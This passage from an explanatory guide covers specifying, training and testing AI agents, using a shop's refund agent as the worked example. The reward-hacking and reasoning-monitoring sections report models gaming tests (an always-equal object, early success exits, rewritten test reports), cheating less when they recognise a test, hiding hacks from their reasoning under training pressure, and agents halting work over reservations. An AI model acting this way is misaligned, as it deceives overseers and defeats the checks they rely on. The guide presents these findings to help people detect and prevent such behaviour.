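4. The agent may pay refunds of up to €50 without approval. An operator must approve larger refunds.
5. The agent never refuses a refund. It passes the request to an operator with its reasons.
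6. The operator sees all messages and photographs, the whole order and every earlier refund on it. For refunds above €200, the operator records a decision before seeing the agent's.
7. Card refunds leave the next morning, and an operator can cancel them until then.
8. Any operator can stop all payments. Open conversations then go to staff.
9. The log gives the evidence, the rule and the approver for each refund, in words a support worker can follow.
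10. The domain expert may change clauses 1 to 3. Only the head of customer service may change the others.

Clauses 1 to 3 belong mainly in the prompt, and clauses 4 to 9 mainly in the software. The prompt should still state the €50 limit, so that the model doesn't promise a customer €120 on the spot.

Cao audited the airline and shop policies by checking whether each clause covers the situation at hand, deals with edge cases, and combines clearly with other clauses, and whether it relies on anything unstated. This works before anyone has run an agent. Cao found all 17 loopholes in the two policies by reading the text with help from an AI system, and agents' failures later confirmed five of them.

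Clauses 2 and 4 are ambiguous when combined. Suppose a customer reports a broken €35 kettle on Monday and a broken €30 toaster from the same order on Wednesday. Clause 2 treats each item separately, so the agent could pay both refunds, €65 in total, without approval. But if the €50 limit applies to the whole order, the toaster refund needs an operator's approval. The file in the previous example has the same flaw because it checks only the amount of each payment. It would even allow the agent to refund a €120 mixer in three payments of €40.

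The head of customer service chooses the stricter reading, and clause 4 becomes: "The agent may pay a refund without approval only if the total refunded on that order, in all conversations, stays at or below €50. Otherwise an operator decides before any more is paid." The engineer changes the payment tool to add up past refunds itself, and includes the kettle and the toaster in the test cases. Under the new clause, if ten customers a day make a second claim that crosses the limit, checking those claims takes an hour, which is half of the operator's time. The clause doesn't mention store credit, so the shop still has to decide whether that counts towards the €50.

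A model can help look for such problems, but simply asking it to list them works poorly. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) compared plain prompting with a structured search on technical standards for how computers communicate. The structured search with the weakest model found about half of the gaps that span several steps, while plain prompting of the strongest model found about a third.

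*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows two remedies from American law: rewriting unclear rules, and telling whoever applies them how to interpret them. Both showed some promise in the paper's experiments. The shop could adopt a rule of interpretation such as "if a clause has two reasonable readings, pass the case to staff". It shouldn't rely on this rule alone, because an agent may not notice the ambiguity. In Cao's tests, GPT-5 interpreted one cancellation rule differently across runs of the same task.

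### Who should write the specification

Evidence from coding agents suggests that knowledge of the subject matters more than programming skill. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80 per cent of the decisions about how to do it.

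A model rated each user's expertise in the task at hand. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by telling the agent exactly which rules a script must enforce. Novices' sessions reached verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher. "Verified" means there was firm evidence in the session, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19 per cent of the time, and everyone else 5 to 7 per cent. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34 per cent of the time and people in other jobs 29 per cent.

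These comparisons adjust for the type, value and subject of the work, but they can't prove that expertise caused the success. Models judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the results afterwards. Still, the support worker should probably write the refund rules, with the engineer asking questions. The worker doesn't need to be the shop's top expert on returns, because most of the gain came between novice and intermediate.

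Several people usually need to agree on the rules, and concrete cases help them agree. *Botender* (2025) describes a tool that online communities use to design a bot together and discuss how it should behave in example cases. Six communities produced more than 100 proposals and 800 saved test cases. Participants were more likely to revise a proposal in response to cases the tool showed them, which is direct evidence that the tool changed designs, though not that the revised bots were better. *PolicyPad* (2025) applies a similar idea to specialist policies. Its researchers first spent 15 weeks observing 19 workshops in which nine mental-health experts and OpenAI drafted rules for a model's replies to people in distress.

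### Design guidelines

Published guidelines can help a team notice things it hasn't thought of. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) describes how Microsoft reduced 168 candidate guidelines to 18 short rules and asked practitioners whether they were clear and applicable. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) summarises Google's guidebook, which recommends automating unpleasant tasks where people agree on the correct method, and assisting people with tasks where they don't. That supports the shop's decision to leave refusals to staff.

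These guidelines predate today's agents. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives 14 newer principles from 106 papers. One is that people and agents should be able to renegotiate control as the task and its risks change. A team can check this by asking whether users can inspect, interrupt, override and redirect the agent's actions. Another is to guard most carefully against the most harmful errors. In one study the paper cites, acting wrongly damaged trust more than failing to act, which favours an agent that passes doubtful refunds to staff.

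Three of the researchers used the principles to rate nine products, including ChatGPT and Claude Code, from −2 to +2. The products scored fairly well on principles for the conversation itself and worst, at −1.22, on preventing unhealthy dependence. So the principles can expose weaknesses, but the researchers didn't check whether developers went on to improve the products. A trial comparing teams that design with the principles and teams that design without them would be more convincing.

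### Specifying first or building first

In *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners at 14 organisations and found that the usual handover, in which designers finish a specification and engineers build it, works badly for AI products. Designers struggled to define the experience before they knew what the model could do, and engineers needed to know about users in order to choose data. Successful teams delayed committing to a solution and shared rough technical details across roles. The failure of the Bangkok chatbot's first prototype is consistent with these findings. Prototypes have become much cheaper since 2022.

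But a prototype reveals only the problems that come up while people are watching. Yang and colleagues warn that trial and error covers a small part of possible behaviour and easily misses critical requirements that are rarely violated. The shop could test its agent for a month without encountering a fraudster who splits a claim into three.

The shop should therefore specify in advance anything that would cause serious problems if discovered late, including the permissions, the payment limits, the overnight hold and the stop button. It can learn the rest, such as how dark a photograph is too dark, from a prototype that drafts refunds but cannot access the payment tool. If the agent got 10 of the 200 past requests wrong in the feasibility trial, the support worker can sort them into cases where it broke a clear rule and cases where no clause gave an answer. The engineer deals with the broken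 rules, and each unanswered case becomes a new clause and a new test.

Someone also has to reread each new clause alongside the old ones. The maintainers of the airline benchmark revised individual tasks but not the policy, so two tasks that depend on the same unclear clause now have opposite correct answers.

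## Training: turning human judgment into a signal the model learns from

The shop wrote its specification for people and ordinary software. To change a model by training, it also needs a training signal, which is information the learning procedure uses to make some outputs more likely and others less likely. People can supply this signal in several forms, but each loses some of what they mean.

### Six forms of human input

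Suppose a customer wants a refund for a broken kettle and sends a photo too dark to show any damage. The shop's staff have six ways to express what they want the agent to do.

| Form | At the shop | What it conveys | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A support worker's own reply to this customer | What good work looks like, including habits nobody has written down | Which features of the reply matter |
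| Label | "Too dark" on the photograph | A verdict on one item | The reason for it |
| Comparison | "Reply A is better than reply B" | Relative quality, even where nobody can define it | Whether either reply is good enough |
| Rubric | Two points for asking for evidence, one for a polite tone | The reasons and their weights | Anything not on the sheet |
| Reward function | Code that gives a point if the refund matches the order | An exact goal that software can check millions of times | Anything the code can't measure |
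| Written principle | "Never promise money before checking the claim" | An intention that covers new cases | How to settle a borderline case |

Developers of large models combine these forms. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists example responses, human preferences and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Anthropic trains Claude with human feedback and a written constitution.

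Most application teams never train a large model, but they collect the same kinds of input. They put the support worker's best replies into the prompt as examples, turn the principles into standing instructions, and use labels and rubrics to decide which of two prompts works better. Some teams automate the comparison with a program that writes many variants of a prompt, scores each on labelled cases and keeps the one that scores highest. This doesn't change the model's parameters, but faulty scoring can still lead the program to pick the wrong prompt. A team might also train a small model for one narrow job. The shop could use 2,000 labelled photographs to train one that detects when a picture is too dark, so that the agent can ask for another.

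### From comparisons to behaviour

Suppose the shop fine-tunes a small model to write its replies. The domain expert writes labelling instructions, and annotators follow them to choose the better reply in each pair. In 1,000 of these pairs, reply A asks for a clearer photograph, while reply B apologises warmly and promises the money.

The engineer uses the choices to train a reward model, which takes a conversation and a reply and produces a score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

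P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

At first the reward model might score A at 0.2 and B at 0.6, which predicts that annotators will choose A 40 per cent of the time. They actually chose it in 800 of the 1,000 pairs. Training adjusts the scores until the prediction reaches 80 per cent, which takes a difference of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Scores of 6.39 and 5 would fit just as well as 1.39 and 0, because the prediction depends only on the difference, so the shop can't learn from comparisons whether either reply is good enough to send.

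The reward model can now score replies that nobody has compared. In the final step, the small model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the learning procedure makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty usually discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour. The best possible result under that penalty is

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

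where β is the strength of the penalty. If the old odds were even and β is 0.5, the new odds are 16 to 1, so the model writes A rather than B 94 per cent of the time. The trained model is more one-sided than the annotators were. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but they start from the same formula.

### Errors in labels and errors in instructions

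The same arithmetic shows how far different mistakes spread. Suppose the expert had instructed annotators to choose the reply that would leave the customer happier, and only 30 per cent of them had then chosen A.

| What went wrong | Choices for A | r_A − r_B | Trained model writes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 1.39 | 94% |
| One wrong label in 1,000 | 79.9% | 1.38 | 94% |
| One label in ten wrong at random | 74% | 1.05 | 89% |
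| "Choose the reply that leaves the customer happier" | 30% | −0.85 | 16% |

Even with 100 random labelling mistakes, the model still asks for a photograph in most cases. But one bad sentence in the annotators' instructions reverses that behaviour, and the reward model may also favour generous promises for missing parcels and late deliveries, which nobody compared. Collecting more labels won't help, because new annotators will follow the same sentence. The expert can catch such errors with little work by labelling 30 pairs before the annotators start, then asking two of them to label the same pairs from the written instructions alone.

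A similar error can happen even when people have done their part correctly. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's account of a dataset meant to teach a model to report its own bad behaviour. A bug gave every turn by the model full weight in training, so the model also learned to behave badly. At that stage, it was about twice as likely as an earlier model to continue harmful text placed at the start of its reply. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from a point before the dataset was introduced.

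### Tools for collecting judgments

An annotation interface shows a person an item and records their verdict. At the shop, it should show the whole conversation and the relevant clause, randomize which reply appears on the left, and offer a "can't tell" button so that annotators don't have to guess. It should also record how long each judgment took and how confident the annotator was. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) built their own rating platform for *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* because general survey tools didn't give them enough control.

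Disagreement analysis looks at where annotators differ. A raw agreement rate can mislead. If two annotators each mark 5 of 100 refunds as undeserved but never pick the same one, they still agree on 90, all of them refunds that neither marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and in this example it is slightly below 0.

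The engineer then has to find out why people disagree. If the disagreements are scattered, they are probably mistakes, and a majority vote will remove many of them. If they cluster around one kind of case, such as gifts the recipient wants to return, the instructions are probably unclear. A majority vote would then hide a decision the domain expert should make.

Active learning uses the current model's predictions to help choose which items people label next, usually those with the least certain predictions. If the reward model gives response A a 50 per cent chance of being preferred to response B, the annotator's answer provides one bit of information. If it gives A a 98 per cent chance, the answer provides 0.14 bits on average, so it would take about seven such labels to get one bit.

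This method can waste effort on cases people will always disagree about, and it misses mistakes the model makes with confidence. If the model treats every courier record as reliable, the method will never select a forged signature for review, so the shop should choose perhaps a fifth of the items at random.

### Experiments on AI assistance

AI can help annotators by finding evidence, suggesting answers or writing critiques. For example, it might point out that reply B promises money before anyone has seen the damage. But annotators may simply adopt the AI's view, in which case the model learns nothing new from their labels.

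In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared human and AI fact-checking at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users and recruited 475 people to judge their accuracy. Individual judgments were right 75.1 per cent of the time and majority votes 80.6 per cent. An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right 87.7 per cent of the time. It judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence as the share of those judgments that agreed.

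On the 280 sentences where that confidence was 62 per cent or lower, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for people. Giving people those sentences and the AI the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. The researchers picked the threshold using the same sentences, which slightly inflates the result, but combined accuracy also exceeded the AI's alone at a range of other thresholds.

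They then gave people different kinds of help with the low-confidence sentences. Showing only search results and quoted evidence raised the combined accuracy to 91.3 per cent. Adding the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made people rely on it too much. As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the kinds of help that steered people most began to do harm. A team that tests an assistant only once, on beginners, could therefore keep using it after it has become a hindrance.

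*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) later found smaller gains. Combining human and AI answers raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent. Where the AI had low confidence, showing people its top two answers raised their accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent. This improvement came mostly from people adopting correct suggestions, and they rarely overruled wrong ones.

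Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, signs of deception and unsafe plans by agents. Some people worked alone. Others saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order and with reasons. In a third arrangement, Google's Gemini divided the question into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

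| | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy where that model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help (Sonnet's errors) | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| No help (Gemini's errors) | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| Parts filled in by Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

The right-hand column matters most for training, because a model can learn most from labels that correct it. People using Gemini's help corrected far fewer of Gemini's errors, even though the help looks worthwhile on overall accuracy alone. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7 per cent to 81.2 with Sonnet's help and 84.9 with Gemini's.

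The comparisons are observational, so they don't prove that the help caused the drop. The assistants also worked without web search, which probably made them worse on factual questions. But the details are consistent with people deferring to the assistants. In one dataset on deception, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another answer on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time. In a dataset where Shi and colleagues examined Gemini's help closely, Gemini had filled in 96 per cent of the parts, which left people with little to do except review.

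Critiques have also had mixed results. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI critic, CriticGPT, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone. As with refunds above €200, people should decide before they see the AI's view, and the shop should measure how often they correct the AI when it is wrong.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what people wanted. Coding has clear examples because automatic tests often determine the score. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training tasks with deliberate loopholes. A model could define an object that counts as equal to everything, end the program with a success code before the tests ran, or rewrite the test report to read "passed". At the shop, a model rewarded for closing conversations without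 a complaint might promise every customer a refund.

The clearest sign of reward hacking is a gap between the training score and a measure not used in training. Suppose the average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.90 over a week, while the support worker's approval of 50 random replies falls from 80 to 65 per cent. The engineer should stop the run and read the highest-scoring replies, since successful hacks will be among them.

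A dashboard makes such gaps visible during training. The coding experiment tracked the rate of known hacks, how far the model had drifted from its starting point, and how often its written reasoning contained words associated with hacking. But dashboards show only what somebody has chosen to measure. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) describes one of the company's projects, in which several agents stopped looking for new techniques because they had reservations about the task, and said so in a shared notebook. The automated scores looked normal, and somebody opened the notebook only three days later, after wondering why progress was slow.

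People therefore also need a transcript reader, a tool for searching and reading the full record of what a model did. Much of Bronson Schoen's work at Apollo Research consists of reading models' raw reasoning. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, he discusses transcripts in which models reason about how graders will score them. A second model can read every transcript, which no person could do. *CoT Monitoring*, published by OpenAI in 2025, found that a model reading another model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, could detect reward hacking far better than one that saw only actions and outputs. The monitoring model can be weaker than the one it monitors.

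Fixing a loophole takes less work before a training run than after it. In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them. Some environments stayed closed until people could review them by hand.

Developers can also give a finished model an impossible task and see whether it cheats, but the model may recognise the test. Mowshowitz describes an experimental version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to seek reward. It often cheated on an impossible coding task, but did so significantly less when the task was labelled as a test for reward hacking. According to *why do models task game*, how often DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends on what it believes about oversight, the grader's ability and partial credit.

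Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely than earlier ones to cheat on complex tasks. Gray Swan found in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, cheated in 8 per cent of runs across 25 ordinary scenarios. At that rate, a team running thousands of tasks a day would still see many cases of cheating.

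### Training pressure on Gemini's reasoning

Developers may be tempted to penalise a model's reasoning when it reveals a hack. To estimate the effect of training on reasoning, Google analysed an existing small training run that had put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

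Over the run, features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common, while hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61 per cent less frequent. Anyone watching only those terms would have thought the model was hacking less. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If actual hacks increased in line with those features, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

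In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the training process, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This is only one pair of runs, but it is evidence that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention hacks less.

In OpenAI's earlier experiment, adding a reasoning monitor to the reward did produce more capable and better-aligned agents when training optimized only lightly against it. Mowshowitz opposes the practice altogether in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, arguing that people need the reasoning to detect misbehavior and that training on it teaches the model to defeat that check. His rule seems safer, since a team that optimizes too hard loses the tool it would have used to detect the mistake.

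Keeping reasoning out of the reward is difficult. According to the Anthropic report that Mowshowitz quotes, graders had seen the reasoning in 0.2 per cent of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.1 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, although the company had believed it had removed almost every such leak. An engineer can test for leaks by replacing the reasoning in a saved transcript with unrelated text and scoring it again. If the score changes, the grader can see the reasoning.

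Models' written reasoning may become less useful to overseers even without such accidents. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models can do more without writing their reasoning down, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what they write.

### The filter that was off for eleven months

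People who supply feedback need access to the model, so the feedback system needs its own safeguards. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a long failure of one such safeguard. In May 2025, the company first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but the classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, in many cases poorly.

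A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. Reviewers could not receive alerts, so misuse would have looked the same to them as no misuse. Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, didn't consider these platforms.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people sent in those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 missed few cases of misuse, which Anthropic could measure by planting known examples among the transcripts. Anthropic concluded that other, similar problems were now more likely to exist.

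A shop with a fraud filter can easily guard against the same failure. Blocking and logging should have separate switches, and the engineer should compare the number of messages entering each route with the number the filter records. Software could also send a few known fraudulent requests through every route each morning, including the one the annotators use. If the filter normally stops 95 per cent of them, three misses in a row would happen by chance only once in 8,000 times, so the engineer would know within a day that something was wrong. This seeded-flaw test for software works for training filters too. Anthropic's report also describes data filters that stayed misconfigured through several generations of models before anyone noticed.

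### Replacing human labels with AI feedback

With AI feedback, a model compares or scores outputs using written principles or a rubric. This is fast and cheap, and the model was more accurate at fact-checking than the people Jain and colleagues recruited. Human labels aren't fully reliable. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited a widely used set of human preferences published by Anthropic because the quality of such feedback and its value for safety remained unclear.

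The main argument against using a second model to check the first is that models tend to make the same mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet's errors had a correlation of 0.60 with Gemini's, while a model's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with people's. Someone who always knew which of two sources to trust would be right 74.9 per cent of the time with the two models, and at least 78.1 per cent with one model and people. So a second model is a weaker check on the first than a group of people would be, even when the people are no more accurate.

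Nobody has found a dependable way to exploit this item by item. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence signals and other settings for choosing between the human and the AI answer. On average, even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 percentage points worse than always using the better source. Human labels may be more useful as an independent check on AI labels than as a replacement for some of them.

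An AI model giving feedback will apply a bad instruction to every pair, whereas a human annotator may stop and ask whether the shop really wants to promise money for a dark photograph. But once somebody notices the problem, the model can relabel everything overnight.

Suppose the shop needs 5,000 comparisons at two minutes each. Having people label them would take 167 hours and cost about €5,000 at the operator's rate. The shop could instead have a model label all 5,000 and ask the support worker to label a random 300 without seeing the model's choices. The worker's labelling would take ten hours and cost €300. If the worker and the model disagree on 30, the disagreement rate is 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 14. The worker reads those 30 and finds that 20 concern store credit, which the instructions don't cover. The head of customer service decides the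 rule, the expert adds it to the instructions, and the model labels the 5,000 again. The support worker then needs a fresh random sample to check the new labels, because a rule written to settle those 20 cases will do well on them.

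## Testing: gathering evidence that justifies a release

The refund agent now has a specification, a prompt and a set of example replies. Before customers use it, the release approver needs to know how often this version fails and whether the shop can accept those failures.

### Benchmark scores, application tests and release decisions

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. A score of 90 per cent on a customer-service benchmark describes how a model handled another company's customers, policy and tools. An application test runs the shop's own version, with its prompt and four tools, on the shop's own cases. The software around a model also affects the result. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark based on companies' real requirements, evaluated 14 combinations of six models and four commercial agent products.

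If the agent pays 4 undeserved refunds in 1,000 test conversations, the shop can expect about 8 a day, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 20. At €35 each, these refunds would cost between €100 and €700 a day. The release approver has to judge whether faster replies are worth that much, because the test can't show it.

A version can also pass every test and still be unacceptable. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that made a data store six times faster by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing them. The new version passed all the correctness tests, but nobody had written down that the store must keep the data its users put in it.

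They call a missing or wrong requirement like this a requirement gap. The shop has one if nobody has decided whether store credit counts towards the €50 limit. A model gap is a difference between test conditions and real ones, such as when test customers all send sharp photographs but real customers don't. An evaluation gap is a breach of a written requirement that the tests miss, perhaps because no test makes three claims on one order. More thorough testing can close an evaluation gap, but the shop can only narrow the other two, by asking the people who know what it wants and by watching real use.

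Published evaluations often omit human-centred measures. In the research reviewed by *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (2025), 83 per cent of the work measured technical performance, 30 per cent included human-centred evaluation, and only 15 per cent did both.

### Error analysis

A team can find out what to test through error analysis, which means reading trajectories (the full records of an agent's steps) and sorting the failures. The shop could start with a trial in which the agent drafts refunds for staff.

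The engineer draws 100 trajectories at random. A failure that affects 3 per cent of conversations has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once among them. Adding 30 conversations that ended in complaints would turn up more failures, but the engineer should leave those 30 conversations out when calculating failure rates.

The engineer and the support worker read each trajectory from the beginning, including the tool calls and their results, and note the first thing that went wrong. The final answer alone can be misleading. In a public collection of failed runs, Wang and colleagues found that 26 of one system's 58 runs ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. For most of these runs, the collection's human annotators had blamed a different agent.

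Next, the readers name the failures and group those that the same change would fix. "Opened the wrong order" is a more useful name than "bad reasoning" because it suggests what to change. They then count the failures in each group and estimate the harm they cause.

| Failure | Cases in 100 conversations | Loss per case | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for a photograph the customer had already sent | 9 | €1 | €9 |
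| Opened the wrong one of the customer's orders | 4 | €15 | €60 |
| Missed an earlier refund for the same item | 2 | €60 | €120 |

The rarest failure is the most expensive, so the engineer should probably fix it first.

Finally, the engineer turns each failure into tests. For the missed refund, a script creates an order that was refunded the day before, then sends a message asking for the same refund again. The agent passes if it makes no second payment and an operator receives the case. The script checks the payment record because the agent could send a polite, accurate-sounding reply and still make a wrong payment. The support worker should write several variations of the test and withhold some from the engineer, who might otherwise adjust the prompt until it handles only the known ones.

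Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, used the same approach on a larger scale. They analysed 150 trajectories from multi-agent systems and developed a list of 14 failure types called MAST. Annotators applied the types consistently, with a kappa of 0.88. The researchers then checked a model's labels against human labels and used the model to help extend the collection to more than 1,600 trajectories.

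| Group | Failure types |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Coordination between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting differently from the stated reasoning |
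| Checking the work | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

The shop can use this list as a guide for its own reading. For instance, an agent that asks for the same photograph twice may have lost conversation history. But the list describes teams of agents, and a borrowed list will miss some failures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that work for different people and hold private information. Some of their failures were not in MAST, and three MAST types could not occur in that setting. Even a purpose-built list needs revision. When Wang and colleagues tried their own categories on 20 trajectories, they found 14 points where the categories didn't fit.

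### Human evaluation and model judges

In late 2025, people still did much of the evaluation of deployed agents. In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 74 per cent of the 31 teams that answered a question about evaluation methods used human evaluation, 52 per cent used model judges and 42 per cent used fixed rules. With so few answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for human evaluation is about 57 to 86 per cent. Pan and colleagues state that 74 per cent of systems relied mainly on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure shows only how many teams used it.

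Many of the teams interviewed found it hard to build a test set. Most had none, and four of the five that had one assembled it from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Teams in regulated fields reported spending months collecting and labelling data. An agent that prepares insurance approvals gets real feedback only when a payment is lost or a patient's approval is delayed.

A model judge is an AI model that scores an application's outputs in place of a person. The judge gets the conversation, the reply and a rubric, and returns a verdict such as pass or fail. It can grade 10,000 replies overnight. Ordinary code is better for anything it can check exactly, such as whether a payment exceeded €50, so the judge is left with questions that code can't settle that way, such as whether a reply promised money too early.

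To validate a judge, the support worker labels a random sample of replies without seeing its verdicts. The engineer uses half of the labels to improve the judge's instructions and the other half to measure its errors. Suppose that the half used for measurement contains 200 replies:

| | Support worker passes | Support worker fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 166 | 14 |
| Judge fails | 2 | 18 |

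The judge agrees with the support worker on 184 of the 200 replies, or 92 per cent, but catches only 18 of the 32 bad replies, a catch rate of 56 per cent. The agreement rate is high despite the misses because most of the replies are good. The engineer should read the 14 missed replies, which may share a cause that a clearer rubric could fix.

A judge's verdicts may also depend less on the rubric than its explanations suggest. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept medical conversations and replies the same but reversed the meaning of the rubric, which should have reversed every verdict. The verdict changed in only 16.8 per cent of cases with Gemma and 32.2 per cent with LLaMA. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed rubrics, and some may have been faulty despite manual checks. The shop can run the same test in an afternoon by reversing "never promise money before checking the claim"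 and having the judge grade 50 replies again.

People should write the rubric, or at least correct it. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment on 1,147 difficult comparisons in which human-written rubrics improved judges' accuracy by an average of 27 per cent over model-written ones. The models' rubrics focused on features such as format and length and often left out whether a task was feasible or safe.

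### Criteria that change during grading

The support worker's labels can change too. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of nine practitioners who used EvalGen to build automatic checks for a model that extracted names from tweets. EvalGen suggests criteria, asks the user to grade some outputs as good or bad, and selects the checks that best match those grades.

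Grading outputs changed what participants were looking for, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Some wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted the criteria they had. For example, two people at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most items were proper nouns. One of them also twice gave a bad grade to an output they considered acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

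People might have settled on stable criteria with longer practice, but Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because people adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw. A new model or prompt produces different outputs, which could lead people to change their criteria again.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also found that evaluators still disagreed and changed their standards across three rounds of grading. They tended to favour dense answers with many references, even when the references were of doubtful quality. Clarifying a rubric without human input doesn't solve the problem either. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model edited rubrics without human labels, after which model judges agreed more with one another but no more with people.

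The shop should therefore expect to grade twice. The support worker reads perhaps 50 replies to settle the criteria, writes the criteria down with examples, and regrades those 50. The worker should then grade a new sample under the written criteria and use those labels to measure the judge. If a new case forces another change to the criteria, the worker should regrade the earlier replies that the change affects.

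### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Suppose the judge grades 10,000 test replies and passes 92 per cent. On the 200 replies in the table, drawn at random from the 10,000, the judge passes 90 per cent and the support worker passes 84 per cent. The judge's pass rate on the sample is 6 percentage points too high, so the shop can subtract 6 from 92 and estimate that 86 per cent of all the replies are good.

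Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a general form of this correction, known as prediction-powered inference:

corrected rate = H + λ × (J_all − J_sample)

H is the human pass rate on the sample, and J_all and J_sample are the judge's pass rates on all outputs and on the sample. With λ = 1, the result is 84 + (92 − 90) = 86 per cent. With λ = 0, the judge's verdicts have no effect and the result is 84 per cent. Software can choose the λ that makes the estimate most precise. This value is lower when the judge's verdicts are poor predictors of human verdicts.

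The correction removes the judge's average bias but leaves uncertainty from the small sample of human labels. Here, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 82 to 90 per cent, compared with about 79 to 89 using the 200 human labels alone. The judge's 10,000 verdicts therefore narrow the interval about as much as 145 extra human labels would.

The labelled sample has to be random. If the worker labels only replies that customers complained about, the 6-point correction won't apply to the rest. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a different formula for samples with a different mix of good and bad replies:

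corrected rate = (J_all + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

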